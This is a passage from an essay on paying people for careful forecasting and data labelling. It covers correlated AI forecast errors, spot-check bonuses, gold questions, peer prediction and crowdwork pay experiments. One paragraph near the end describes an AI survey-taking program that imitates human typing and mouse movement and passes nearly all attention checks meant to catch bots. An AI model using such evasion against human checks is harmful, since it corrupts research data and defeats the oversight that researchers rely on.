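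### When forecasters share the same mistakes

FutureSearch's answer of 7% looks more convincing because Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. But the two AI systems may have used the same articles, and their underlying models were trained on much of the same text. If so, Preseen's answer only weakly confirms FutureSearch's.

The benefit of adding forecasters depends on how much their errors have in common. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally good, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, where an error is the distance from the right probability. Averaging their forecasts leaves a share

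*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

of one forecaster's average squared error. For five people with a correlation of 0.3, that is 44%. For ten AI systems with a correlation of 0.8, it is 82%, and no number of extra systems would bring it below 80%.

Nobody has measured these correlations on neglected questions, but the football models' forecasts differed very little. Combining all seven improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047. If the combined forecast was a simple average, each model was typically about four percentage points away from it on each result. Asking seven models therefore gave little more information than asking one, though their agreement isn't necessarily a fault, since they were also close to the bookmakers.

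Adding more bots can make a forecast worse. In Metaculus' spring contest, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Some developers look for a variety of models instead of a large number. The maker of the best open-source bot in the spring included xAI's Grok because its errors had less in common with those of the other models.

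People and AI systems can also make the same mistakes. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one, and although a single 5% event proves little, Alexander says forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. A panel of both people and AI systems wouldn't have corrected this error.

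With $6,000, a sponsor with 40 dull questions could pay one person to spend three hours on each. It could instead buy an AI forecast on all 40 for $320 and pay five people to work on each of seven questions. Those seven should include any on which the AI system found few sources or on which different systems disagreed. They should also include one or two picked at random from the rest, because systems that share a mistake will agree with each other.

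## Paying for careful work when most answers are never checked

FutureSearch's question about respiratory infections in 2040 won't resolve for more than 13 years, but anyone hired to research it will want to be paid this month. At that point, a forecast of 7% that took three hours looks the same as one that took three seconds.

Companies that buy data labels have a similar problem. A label is a small judgment, such as whether a photo is harmful or which of two chatbot replies is better. Companies buy them by the thousand from crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, usually for a fixed amount each. Checking a label properly means paying someone else to do the task again, so most labels go unchecked, and a worker who clicks at random earns as much as one who judges carefully.

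### How often to check

Suppose the sponsor checks a random sample of answers and pays a bonus for each one that is right. Taking care costs the worker $2 per task and raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 90%. If the sponsor checks a share *r* of the tasks and the bonus is *B*, a guesser expects 0.5 × *r* × *B* per task. A careful worker expects 0.9 × *r* × *B*, less the $2. Care is worthwhile if

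*r* × *B* × (0.9 − 0.5) ≥ $2

so the checking rate times the bonus must be at least $5. A sponsor who checks everything can offer $5, and one who checks 10% of tasks has to offer $50. The table assumes that each check costs the sponsor $10.

| Share of tasks checked | Smallest bonus | Cost of checking, per task | Chance that a careful worker earns no bonus in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 | $10.00 | Almost none |
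| 50% | $10 | $5.00 | Almost none |
| 10% | $50 | $1.00 | 15% |
| 1% | $500 | $0.10 | 83% |

A careful worker earns an average bonus of $4.50 per task in every row, so checking less often saves money on checks without raising the average bonus. But the worker takes on more risk and must trust the sponsor to pay $500. As with hired forecasters, the bonus can be smaller if the sponsor has more work to offer.

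Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, generalize this condition to allow for checkers who make mistakes. If the checker is right 95% of the time, a careful worker's answer matches the checker's 86% of the time, and the checking rate times the bonus must be at least $5.56.

The problem is bigger when one answer is usually right. If 95% of photos are harmless, a worker can be right 95% of the time by calling all of them harmless. If care raises that to 98%, the checking rate times the bonus must be at least $67.

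### Questions with known answers

A sponsor can mix in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that look like all the others, instead of checking answers afterwards. An expert answers each gold question once, and the sponsor can then use it to test hundreds of workers. The sponsor can also choose gold photos so that half are harmful, which means a worker who calls every photo harmless gets half of them wrong.

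Paying one bonus for reaching a pass mark costs the sponsor less than paying for each right answer. Suppose ten of a worker's 100 tasks are gold. If the sponsor pays $50 for each right gold answer, a careful worker collects $450 on average and a guesser $250. If the sponsor instead pays a single bonus for getting at least eight of the ten right, a careful worker has a 93% chance of earning it and a guesser only 5%. A bonus of $229 is then enough to make being careful on all 100 tasks better for the worker than guessing on all of them.

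But the worker could do slightly better by guessing on about one task in 20. That saves $10 of effort and lowers the expected bonus by only about $9. To make care worthwhile on every task, the sponsor has to offer about $290, which costs $270 on average.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how people who label data for training language models adjust their effort when they are tested with gold questions, whose answers are already known. Workers who are almost sure to pass can relax, so they end up close to the pass mark, where luck still matters. If they always took the same care, adding gold questions would quickly remove luck from the result. Liu and colleagues prove that with *n* gold questions, the variance in who passes may shrink only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). At that rate, going from 100 gold questions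 to 400 would cut the variance by a little over half. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

They also recommend gold questions that have a clear answer and resemble the ordinary ones. To find some, they used a reward model, a program that predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. They picked the comparisons for which its predictions were furthest from 50%. In most of the six datasets they tried, its predictions for the top tenth of comparisons matched people's choices more than 90% of the time.

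Liu and colleagues then compared these gold questions with ones that contained an instruction, such as "Please select the first option", in a test with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. People who got every gold question right were more accurate on the ordinary questions than people who missed at least one, and this gap was wider with the gold questions that had no instruction. So a sponsor can use such questions to find careful workers, but it is less clear whether they make anyone more careful. The method also selects easy comparisons, so a worker could pass by taking care over those and guessing on the hard ones.

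Workers can learn to recognise gold questions because sponsors reuse them. Suppose 100 workers each label 45 ordinary photos and five gold ones, drawn from pools of 1,500 and 20. Each ordinary photo then goes to three workers and each gold photo to 25. Workers who compare notes will soon spot the ones that keep coming up. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions the known problem of workers flagging repeated gold questions, and says sponsors need a cheap way to make new ones.

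In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool what they have seen and warns them about likely gold questions. In their experiment, workers with the plug-in spent longer on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the rest, so the overall quality of the work rose. People who installed such a tool to save time might behave worse.

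If a sponsor waits until the work is finished and then picks a random sample for an expert to check, workers can't recognise the checks while they work. But the expert has to do new work for each batch.

### Combining several labels

A sponsor can also buy several labels for each task. If three careful workers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three guess, the majority is right only half the time, so the sponsor still needs workers to be careful.

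A simple majority vote counts every worker equally, which wastes information when some are better than others. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each worker's accuracy without any known answers. A simplified version starts with the majority answer to each task and counts how often each worker agrees with the majority. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to workers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The full version estimates each worker's error rates separately for each kind of answer, so it can correct for a worker who labels too many photos harmful.

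Suppose the method estimates that one worker is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first calls a photo harmful and the others call it harmless. If harmful and harmless photos are equally common, the odds that this one is harmful are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

or four to one. The photo is therefore 80% likely to be harmful, although the majority said otherwise.

The method can fail badly when workers are careless in the same way. If three of five workers call every photo harmless, the majority answer is always "harmless", and those three start with perfect scores. A few gold questions would expose them.

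### Paying forecasters before the event

A sponsor who wants a forecast for 2040 can pay according to something that happens sooner, such as what a trusted researcher concludes after studying the question. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher with a record of checking the claims in non-fiction books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, such as that Britain's laws were more favourable to industry than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on a first estimate of how likely each was to be true.

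Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. They received a fixed sum, plus a payment for predicting her verdict better than the group did. She researched eight of the ten claims, picked at random. Nobody knew in advance which ones she would research, so it was worth working on all of them.

The combined predictions of a group of 19 forecasters, recruited mostly through forecasting sites and events, were about as good as giving a 70% chance to something that then happened. Van Nostrand's own first estimates and the predictions of a second group, made up of crowdworkers, were closer to giving it a 5% chance. The crowdworkers spent less effort and didn't know whose verdict they were predicting.

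*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* estimates that the group of 19 forecasters cost 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand directly. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* estimates that a dollar spent on them produced about 73% as much value as a dollar spent on her. At $50 an hour, she would cost $37.50 per claim and they would cost $45. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might be better value, although the first person to predict was often one of the best.

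The main attraction is that forecasters can cover more claims than one researcher has time to examine. The spot-check condition implies that if Van Nostrand examined eight claims out of 100 instead of eight out of ten, the payment for each examined claim would have to be ten times as large. The trial didn't test such infrequent checking.

Forecasters paid this way also have a reason to predict the researcher's mistakes. Van Nostrand was consistent when she went back to her verdicts, but she could still have been wrong. Before reaching her verdicts, she had also read the sources that the forecasters found, with their opinions removed. That may have brought her verdicts closer to the forecasters' predictions.

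### Markets that choose what to check

Prices can also help a sponsor decide which answers to check. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists, with $50 each, trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. A decision market is one whose prices help determine what the organisers do next. The traders knew that the organisers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest.

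If the organisers had repeated only those 24, nobody would have had a reason to study an experiment likely to finish in the middle. So they also picked two of the other 17 at random, and scaled up the payoffs on those two to make up for the low chance of being picked. A chance of two in 17 calls for payoffs 8.5 times as large. This follows from the spot-check condition, which requires a bigger reward when checks are rarer.

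Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated (83%), compared with four of the 12 with the lowest (33%). If prices were unrelated to replication, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time. Someone who expected all of the top group to replicate and all of the bottom group to fail would have been right about 18 of the 24 (75%). That is close to the 73% in the earlier replication markets, though these 24 should have been easier to predict because Holzmeister and colleagues left out most of the experiments with mid-range prices.

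Holzmeister calls the result a "proof of concept" in *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* (Center for Open Science, 2024). A sponsor would still have to decide how to use the prices. It might, for example, repeat the experiments most likely to be wrong, or those where an error would do the most harm. In either case, it would need to include a few others at random.

### Paying people to agree

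A sponsor who can't check any answers can still pay people based on how their answers compare with each other's, which economists call peer prediction. Paying only for agreement doesn't work, because everyone can agree by calling every photo harmless.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway. In the simplest version, a worker gains a point for matching a peer's answer on the same photo and loses a point if their answer on a second photo matches the peer's answer on a third. Two workers who call every photo harmless gain one point and lose one, so they earn nothing.

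Suppose half the photos are harmful and careful workers are right 90% of the time. Two of them agree on the same photo if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. They agree on different photos 50% of the time, so each earns 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 points on average. At $6.25 a point, those points just cover the $2 cost of care.

| What workers do | Agreement on the same photo | Agreement on different photos | Average pay | Pay after the cost of care |
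|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes care | 82% | 50% | $2.00 | $0 |
| One worker guesses while the rest take care | 50% | 50% | $0 for the guesser | $0 |
| Everyone says "harmless" | 100% | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone calls dark photos harmful, and half are dark | 100% | 50% | $3.13 | $3.13 |

Any rate above $6.25 a point makes careful work better for workers than guessing, as long as the others are careful too. The rate has to be much higher when one answer is far more common than the other. If only 5% of photos are harmful, careful workers earn 0.06 points on average, and the sponsor has to pay about $33 a point. Individual scores can be negative, so the sponsor has to deduct them from other earnings or add a fixed sum to every payment.

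Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work pays at least as well as any other pattern of behaviour that no worker would want to abandon on their own. But their proof assumes that a worker who makes no effort can do no better than toss a coin. The last row of the table covers the case where everyone can see something without effort, such as how dark a photo is. Even if darkness is unrelated to harm, workers who all base their answers on it earn more than careful ones, without making any effort. Nobody gains by being the only careful worker, because a careful answer would match the others only half the time.

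Gao and colleagues prove that this can happen under any rule that relies only on workers' answers and doesn't require the sponsor to know how those answers should be distributed. Their main example is students grading each other's essays, who can all grade by length or grammar. Forecasters have an even better cue in a published median or market price, which gives them all the same number to copy.

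### Why spot checks may need less checking

A sponsor could combine the two methods by checking some answers and paying for agreement on the rest. Gao and colleagues find that this usually makes things worse. They propose instead paying for accuracy on the checked answers and paying a flat fee for the others.

With a $50 bonus and a flat fee for unchecked answers, the sponsor in the earlier example has to check 10% of tasks. If it instead pays for agreement on unchecked answers, workers who go by darkness earn $3.13 on each, while careful workers earn $2.00. The bonus then has to make up for that difference as well as the extra effort of taking care. The sponsor has to check about 15% of tasks before workers do as well when everyone takes care as when everyone goes by darkness. With the flat fee, a worker also doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

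Dasgupta and Ghosh disagree, calling random checks very wasteful at the scale needed. The number of checks needed depends on the largest bonus the sponsor can pay. At $5 it has to check every task, but at $50 it can leave 90% unchecked. Gao and colleagues also ignore the cost of the rewards, which makes sense for grades or points but not for money. In the example, spot checks cost an average bonus of $4.50 per task, while paying for agreement costs $2 if everyone is careful.

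The practical evidence is thin. Gao and colleagues report that spot checks worked well over three years of grading in a large class. They cite three studies in which people answered honestly under peer prediction and one in which people settled on uninformative answers.

### Peer prediction in two experiments

Peer prediction should suit slow questions, because a sponsor can pay forecasters every day instead of making them wait for the outcome. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested this with 891 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers forecast 18 events, such as a football result and the price of Bitcoin, and could update their forecasts for seven days. Mandal and colleagues divided the workers into four groups, adapted a rule related to Dasgupta and Ghosh's to probabilities, and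 set the payments so that every group would average about 4 cents per question per day.

| How the group was paid | Workers | Activity compared with the first group | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, at the end | 207 | – | 0.725 |
| For agreement, daily | 220 | More updates and more return visits | 0.720 |
| For accuracy, with a daily ranking by agreement | 238 | Fewer return visits | 0.726 |
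| Half for accuracy, half for agreement | 226 | More updates and more return visits | 0.717 |

The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Daily payments made people more active, but the differences in average score were no larger than chance could explain. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.75, better than the average worker in any group. Combined forecasts scored much higher, between 0.79 and 0.89. With some ways of combining them, the two groups paid for agreement did significantly worse on easy questions and on those with a steady flow of news.

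Mandal and colleagues recommend showing people a ranking without paying for it. Part of the support comes from the 75 most active workers in each group, where those who saw a ranking updated more. Selecting workers by activity undoes the random assignment, so the comparison is weak. The pay was also only about 72 cents a day for all 18 questions, too little to pay for much research.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, is a form of peer prediction for questions of opinion. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score points for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of people say "yes" and the typical prediction was 20%, a "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 points, while a "no" loses 0.13. The reasoning is that people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence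 of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than others predict, and their honest answer seems likely to score best.

Schoenegger and Verheyen tested this method in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the study's plan before they collected any data. They asked 706 people in the UK how far they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as free choice and the morality of torture. One group heard that an algorithm would score the truthfulness of their answers and that the top third would receive an extra £1. A control group received only the basic £1.15.

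An earlier study by Schoenegger found that the serum changed the answers to four of the same seven statements. In Schoenegger and Verheyen's study, it made no statistically significant difference to any of them, although one came very close to significance. They say a small effect is still possible and don't rule out using the serum. They could measure only whether the answers changed, not whether they became more honest. People can say what they think about torture without doing any research, so the result is little evidence of whether the serum would get anyone to spend three hours researching whooping cough.

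## What pay experiments with crowdworkers found

Careful work is easier to measure when people look for spelling mistakes than when they give opinions about torture, which can't be marked right or wrong. A researcher can plant 20 mistakes in an article and count how many each reader finds. Experiments with tasks like this, most of them on Mechanical Turk, show when pay makes people work more carefully and when it only makes them do more work.

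### Higher pay, more work

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people to sort pictures from traffic cameras into the right order. The cameras took a picture every two seconds, so this was hard when the traffic was slow. As the pay for each set rose from 1 cent to 10 cents, people sorted more sets, but no more accurately.

Accounts differ on what the extra money was paid for. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes it as a fixed payment for each finished task. If so, the result is unsurprising, because someone who gets 10 cents for any ordering earns most by finishing quickly and starting the next set. The Pennsylvania Gazette, reporting on a lecture by Watts, describes the money as a bonus for accuracy. If so, the result is discouraging for a sponsor who wants to pay for careful work.

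The higher rates may not have felt generous to workers. When Mason and Watts asked what the work was worth, those who had been paid more named a higher figure.

In a second experiment, with word puzzles, some people were paid for each word they found and others only for completing a puzzle. Those paid for completing puzzles did better work for less money. The amount offered mattered less than what people had to do to earn it.

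### Bonuses for accuracy

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues paid workers 50 cents each to look for planted spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered the bonus found, on average, 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes than workers who weren't.

Workers who got the extra $1 regardless of how many mistakes they found did just as well as those who had to earn it through accuracy. But the accuracy bonus was cheaper because some workers didn't earn it. Average pay was 97 cents with the accuracy bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one. Each extra mistake found therefore cost about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus, compared with 77 cents with the unconditional one.

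A 5-cent bonus made little difference. The pass mark mattered less than the size of the bonus. Pass marks of 25% and 75% seemed to help about equally, though the evidence for 25% was weaker. A pass mark of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up trying to reach it.

Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 bonus on other tasks. They also checked whether, without a bonus, people who took longer did better work.

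| Task | Workers | Did slower workers do better? | Did the bonus improve accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Saying whether pairs of pictures are identical | 800 invited | Yes | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No clear link | No clear effect; 95% of words were right without it |
| Typing out speech in strong accents | 400 | No clear link | No clear effect; 75% of words were right without it |

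The speech task is the most informative. Workers got a quarter of the words wrong, so they had room to improve, but trying harder doesn't help much if you can't understand the accent. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth also concluded, in an older review of 74 laboratory studies, that performance pay helps on tasks where more effort leads to better results.

Four tasks are a small sample, and the link between time and accuracy is only a correlation. Still, before offering bonuses, a sponsor can run a cheap test by paying a few people a flat fee, recording how long they take and checking whether the slower ones do better. By this test, bonuses look more promising for the online workers in DellaVigna and Pope's forecasting study than for the academics, whose accuracy was less clearly linked to time spent.

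### What workers expect a sponsor to notice

On Mechanical Turk, an employer can reject a worker's submission. The worker then gets nothing, and the rejection lowers an approval rating that other employers look at. So even a flat fee depends somewhat on quality, or workers may believe it does.

Ho and colleagues removed the threat of rejection for some of the proofreaders by telling them that finding a single mistake would guarantee their 50 cents. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the guarantee. The $1 bonus increased the number of mistakes found by about the same amount.

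This could also explain why an unconditional raise improved the proofreading. A worker who fears rejection takes more care when $1.50 is at stake than when 50 cents is. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no such effect because their tasks were easy or their instructions made clear how much work was enough.

Setting an exact target for a bonus can reduce effort. In one experiment, some proofreaders could earn a bonus by finding five mistakes, and others by finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the percentage target could never be more than five. Proofreaders with that target still found 1.9 more mistakes than those with the fixed one, perhaps because they didn't know how many there were.

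Aniket Kittur, Ed Chi and Bongwon Suh saw a larger change when they added questions with checkable answers to a task that asked workers to rate Wikipedia articles. The share of invalid responses fell from 48.6% to 2.5%, and the typical time spent rose from 1.5 minutes to more than four. Workers may have realised that somebody would check their answers. They may also have had to read the article to answer the new questions, which would have improved their ratings anyway.

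Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. Most made little difference, which fits the other evidence, since the performance bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30. Two did better. One penalised workers whose answers disagreed with other people's, and the other paid workers for predicting what others would say. Both may have made workers think harder about the right answer. But with 14 schemes, there is about an even chance that at least one will look effective by luck.

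Together, these experiments suggest that money improves quality when extra effort can change the answer, workers believe that somebody will notice, and the amount seems large enough to be worth the trouble.

### Results that are harder to explain

Yin and colleagues asked workers to find five differences between two pictures. Workers earned 1 cent for taking part and a bonus for finding all five. Effort should help with this task, and a computer checked every answer. Yet workers spent no longer and found no more differences for a 32-cent bonus than for a 4-cent one.

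Ho and colleagues point out that every group was offered a bonus. Even 4 cents was four times the basic pay, so everyone may already have been trying as hard as they were going to. This is plausible, but it means a sponsor can't judge a bonus by its size alone, since 5 cents did little when the basic pay was 50 cents and 4 cents may have been plenty when it was 1 cent.

Changing the bonus did affect performance. Each worker did two of these tasks, and some saw the bonus rise from 4 cents to 32 for the second. These workers increased their time by about a minute and a half more, and their score by 0.3 more differences, than workers who stayed at 4 cents. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, scores dropped by 0.62 relative to workers who were offered 4 cents throughout, even though both groups were offered the same bonus for the second task.

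Yin and colleagues left out the roughly one-fifth of their workers who couldn't say correctly whether the bonus had changed, so the effect on a whole workforce would probably be smaller. Even so, a sponsor who raises pay for one urgent question risks getting worse work when pay goes back to normal.

Very small payments can also do harm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students 50 questions from IQ tests and found that a substantial bonus for right answers improved their results, but students offered a tiny bonus did worse than those offered none. One explanation is that people who would have worked out of pride or interest start to think about the money and decide it isn't worth the effort.

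### Telling workers what the task is for

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the US and India to mark cells in medical images. Each image had 90 cells, and workers had to click as close to the centre of each cell as they could. One group was told that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers. The second was told only that they were marking "objects of interest". The third was told the same, and also that their work would be discarded.

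| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled at least five | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were helping cancer researchers | 81% | 46% | 68% |
| Nothing about the purpose | 76% | 37% | 65% |
| Their work would be discarded | 72% | 34% | 61% |

People did more work when they knew its purpose, but their gain in accuracy over the second group was small enough to be chance. They were less accurate when they knew the work would be discarded. In the earlier experiment with picture tags, by contrast, quality rose slightly but quantity did not.

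The third group's results count against the idea that workers take care only when somebody will notice. They had no reason to aim at all, but they still marked 88% of the cells to within five pixels, compared with 90% in the second group. Some may not have believed the warning, since in a survey afterwards the third group didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the second group did. The least careful may also have left after reading the warning. But many people probably do a job properly out of habit or pride, and a sponsor gets that much care without paying for it.

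### Paying for accuracy in an inflation survey

These tasks all had answers on the screen, but someone making a forecast can go and look for evidence. In a five-minute survey in September 2024, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to predict inflation over the next year (*Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, 2024).

Some respondents got $2 at once and another $4 a year later, regardless of their answers. Others got the $2 and a later bonus that depended on accuracy. A perfect forecast would earn $10, and each percentage point of error would halve that amount, so someone who missed by three points would earn $1.25. The researchers set these amounts so that both groups would expect to earn about the same.

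People predicted inflation of 6.1% on average when no bonus depended on this forecast, and 2.7% when one did. Professional forecasters were predicting 2.1% at the time, and the official figure published a year later was about 2.7%. The average makes people look better informed than they were, because many were still far off even with the bonus. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the forecasts varied, was 24 percentage points without the bonus and 17 with it.

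The bonus seems to have made people more careful without leading them to do much more research. They took longer over their forecasts, rounded them less and relied less on what they thought current inflation was, but they reported only slightly more searching for outside information. Two minutes' thought is enough to stop someone from predicting 50% inflation, but a sponsor interested in whooping cough wants forecasters to find evidence they didn't already have.

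Drobot and colleagues also tried an uncertain reward. In one group, the bonus had an even chance of depending on a later forecast instead of the current one. People in that group were 91% more likely to give an extreme forecast than people who knew the current one would count. An even chance of counting also roughly halves what accuracy on the forecast is worth, so this result doesn't prove that people respond badly to lotteries.

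For the later forecast, respondents saw the Federal Reserve's projections, then divided 100% among several ranges of inflation. Those who could earn a bonus moved their forecasts towards the projections about three times as strongly as those who couldn't. The bonus was $10 times the probability a person had given to the correct range. This rule rewards exaggeration, as the Brier score would without the squaring, so some of the movement may not reflect learning.

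### Paying scientists to review papers

Peer review, which most journals don't pay for, resembles research on a neglected question. It takes hours, few people enjoy it, and an editor can't easily tell whether a reviewer who found no errors looked for any.

In 2014, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor published an experiment with 1,500 reviewers for the *Journal of Public Economics*. Some reviewers had six weeks and others four. A third group could earn $100 by meeting the four-week deadline, and a fourth was told that the journal would publish how long they took. In 2025, Christopher Cotton, David Maslove and colleagues reported on a trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, which alternated between periods of offering $250 per review and periods of offering nothing. *Biology Open* recruited a pool of paid reviewers in advance.

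| Journal | Payment | Willingness to review | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics* | $100 for meeting the deadline | Little or no change | Faster, especially in the week before the deadline | Little or no change |
| *Critical Care Medicine* | $250 per review | 53% accepted, against 48% without pay | 11 days, against 12 | No clear difference |
| *Biology Open* | £220 per review | Reviewers had agreed beforehand | First decision in 4.6 working days, against about 38 days normally | Editors saw no decline |

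None of these journals paid for quality, and unsurprisingly quality stayed the same. The economists paid for speed, and their reviewers worked faster. A shorter deadline alone also made reviewers much faster, at no cost.

The *Critical Care Medicine* trial sent 715 invitations, few enough that a five-point difference in acceptance could easily be chance. Reviewers completed about 50 reviews per 100 invitations with pay and 42 without, which is a larger difference. But the journal had to pay all 50 reviewers to get the extra eight, so each additional review cost about $1,600.

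*Biology Open*'s result is the most striking, but the journal didn't assign papers to the two systems at random. The speed may also be due more to reviewers having already promised to be available than to the £220. A sponsor with many forecasting questions could likewise keep a few researchers on call instead of advertising each question separately.

Payment didn't seem to damage reviewers' goodwill. Once the $100 offer ended, the economists who had received it were no slower than colleagues who had worked to the same deadline without it.

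### Choosing workers and keeping them

Employers often screen crowdworkers by accepting only those with an approval rating above 90%. This is easy to do, but a high rating means only that earlier employers accepted the work, and many of them may not have checked it.

Employers also use short tests and training. Chandler and Kapelner made people watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz before they earned anything, and about a quarter of those who started never finished an image. Some of those who left might have been careless workers, but the researchers can't tell, because they produced no work to judge.

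Paying workers to pass a test can attract cheats. One researcher offered 50 cents to anyone who passed a quiz on the rules of an experiment. Two people accepted as many copies of the task as they could, passed the quiz on each and collected about $200 without taking part in the experiment. Limiting each worker to one attempt solved the problem.

Volunteers can do better work than paid workers. On one image-labelling task, volunteers labelled fewer images each than Mechanical Turk workers but agreed with experts more often. Showing volunteers their progress roughly doubled the number of images they labelled. However, people may not volunteer to answer questions about whooping cough.

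Long sessions seem to make people less accurate, though the evidence is hard to interpret. In the tumour experiment, accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower after the tenth image than in the first five. Workers may have been tired, but the pay had also fallen from 10 cents for the first image to 2 cents from the ninth onwards. At the usual five minutes per image, 2 cents works out to 24 cents an hour, so anyone who continued had reason to rush. One person labelled 77 images in two hours and 35 minutes, or about two minutes each, and earned $1.90.

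Low hourly earnings are common. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. Only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour. The average employer paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying employers posted far more work.

Higher pay may do more to keep workers than to improve their work. In an experiment that hired 359 Mechanical Turk workers for a series of surveys, neither starting pay nor raises had a substantial effect on performance, but better-paid workers were less likely to drop out. Lower turnover could be worth paying for if a sponsor has spent money finding and training good workers.

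An unexpected raise may do more on longer jobs. Duncan Gilchrist and colleagues hired people through the freelancing website oDesk for jobs of about three hours. Some accepted $3 an hour and then learned that they would get $4. They did better work than people who had agreed to either rate from the start. Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect on Mechanical Turk and didn't find it, but their tasks took only nine minutes on average, which may have been too short for gratitude to affect the work.

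Outside crowdwork, the economist Edward Lazear studied a car windscreen replacement company that switched from hourly wages to payment for each windscreen fitted. Output per worker rose by 44%. Quality didn't suffer, partly because a badly fitted windscreen soon cracks or leaks, and the company made the worker who fitted it redo the job unpaid. Piecework is riskier for forecasts and labels, where a fault may take years to appear or may never be noticed.

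Large labelling projects have struggled to get careful work. In June 2025, *Inc.* magazine described internal documents from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Contributors to a project for Google had sent in gibberish, false information and text written by chatbots.

### When workers use AI to answer

Most of the experiments on bonuses date from before 2016, when workers had to put in more effort to give better answers. Workers can now paste the task into a chatbot instead.

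In 2023 experiments published in 2025, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to summarise text and estimated that about 30% used a language model. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut that share by about half. However, workers who were asked not to use AI wrote summaries that contained less of the essential information.

In another 2025 paper, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero report that 34% of the people they surveyed on Prolific admitted using AI to help answer open-ended questions. The true share could be higher, since some may not have wanted to admit it. The AI-assisted answers were more alike than the answers people wrote themselves.

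AI-generated survey answers are getting harder to detect. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI program that takes surveys by itself, and it passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and bots. The program reads at a human pace, moves the mouse and types one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections, so a sponsor who looks for pasted text or suspiciously quick answers would miss it. Westwood's experiment doesn't measure how many crowdworkers use such a program.

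Language models weaken the older advice in several places. A model can find 20 planted spelling mistakes in seconds, so a bonus for accuracy may now lead workers to use a better model instead of reading more carefully. Gold questions still show whether an answer is right, but an AI system can answer them as easily as the rest of the task. The test that compares time with accuracy also fails if the fastest workers have the best software.

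Paying a person $150 for three hours of research makes little sense if they buy an $8 forecast and keep the difference, though a sponsor who only wants correct labels may not mind. Asking several people also helps less if they all consult similar models. If this raises the correlation between five forecasters' errors from 0.3 to 0.8, averaging their forecasts leaves 84% of one forecaster's average squared error instead of 44%.

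## Recruiting careful human judgment for tedious AI safety evaluations

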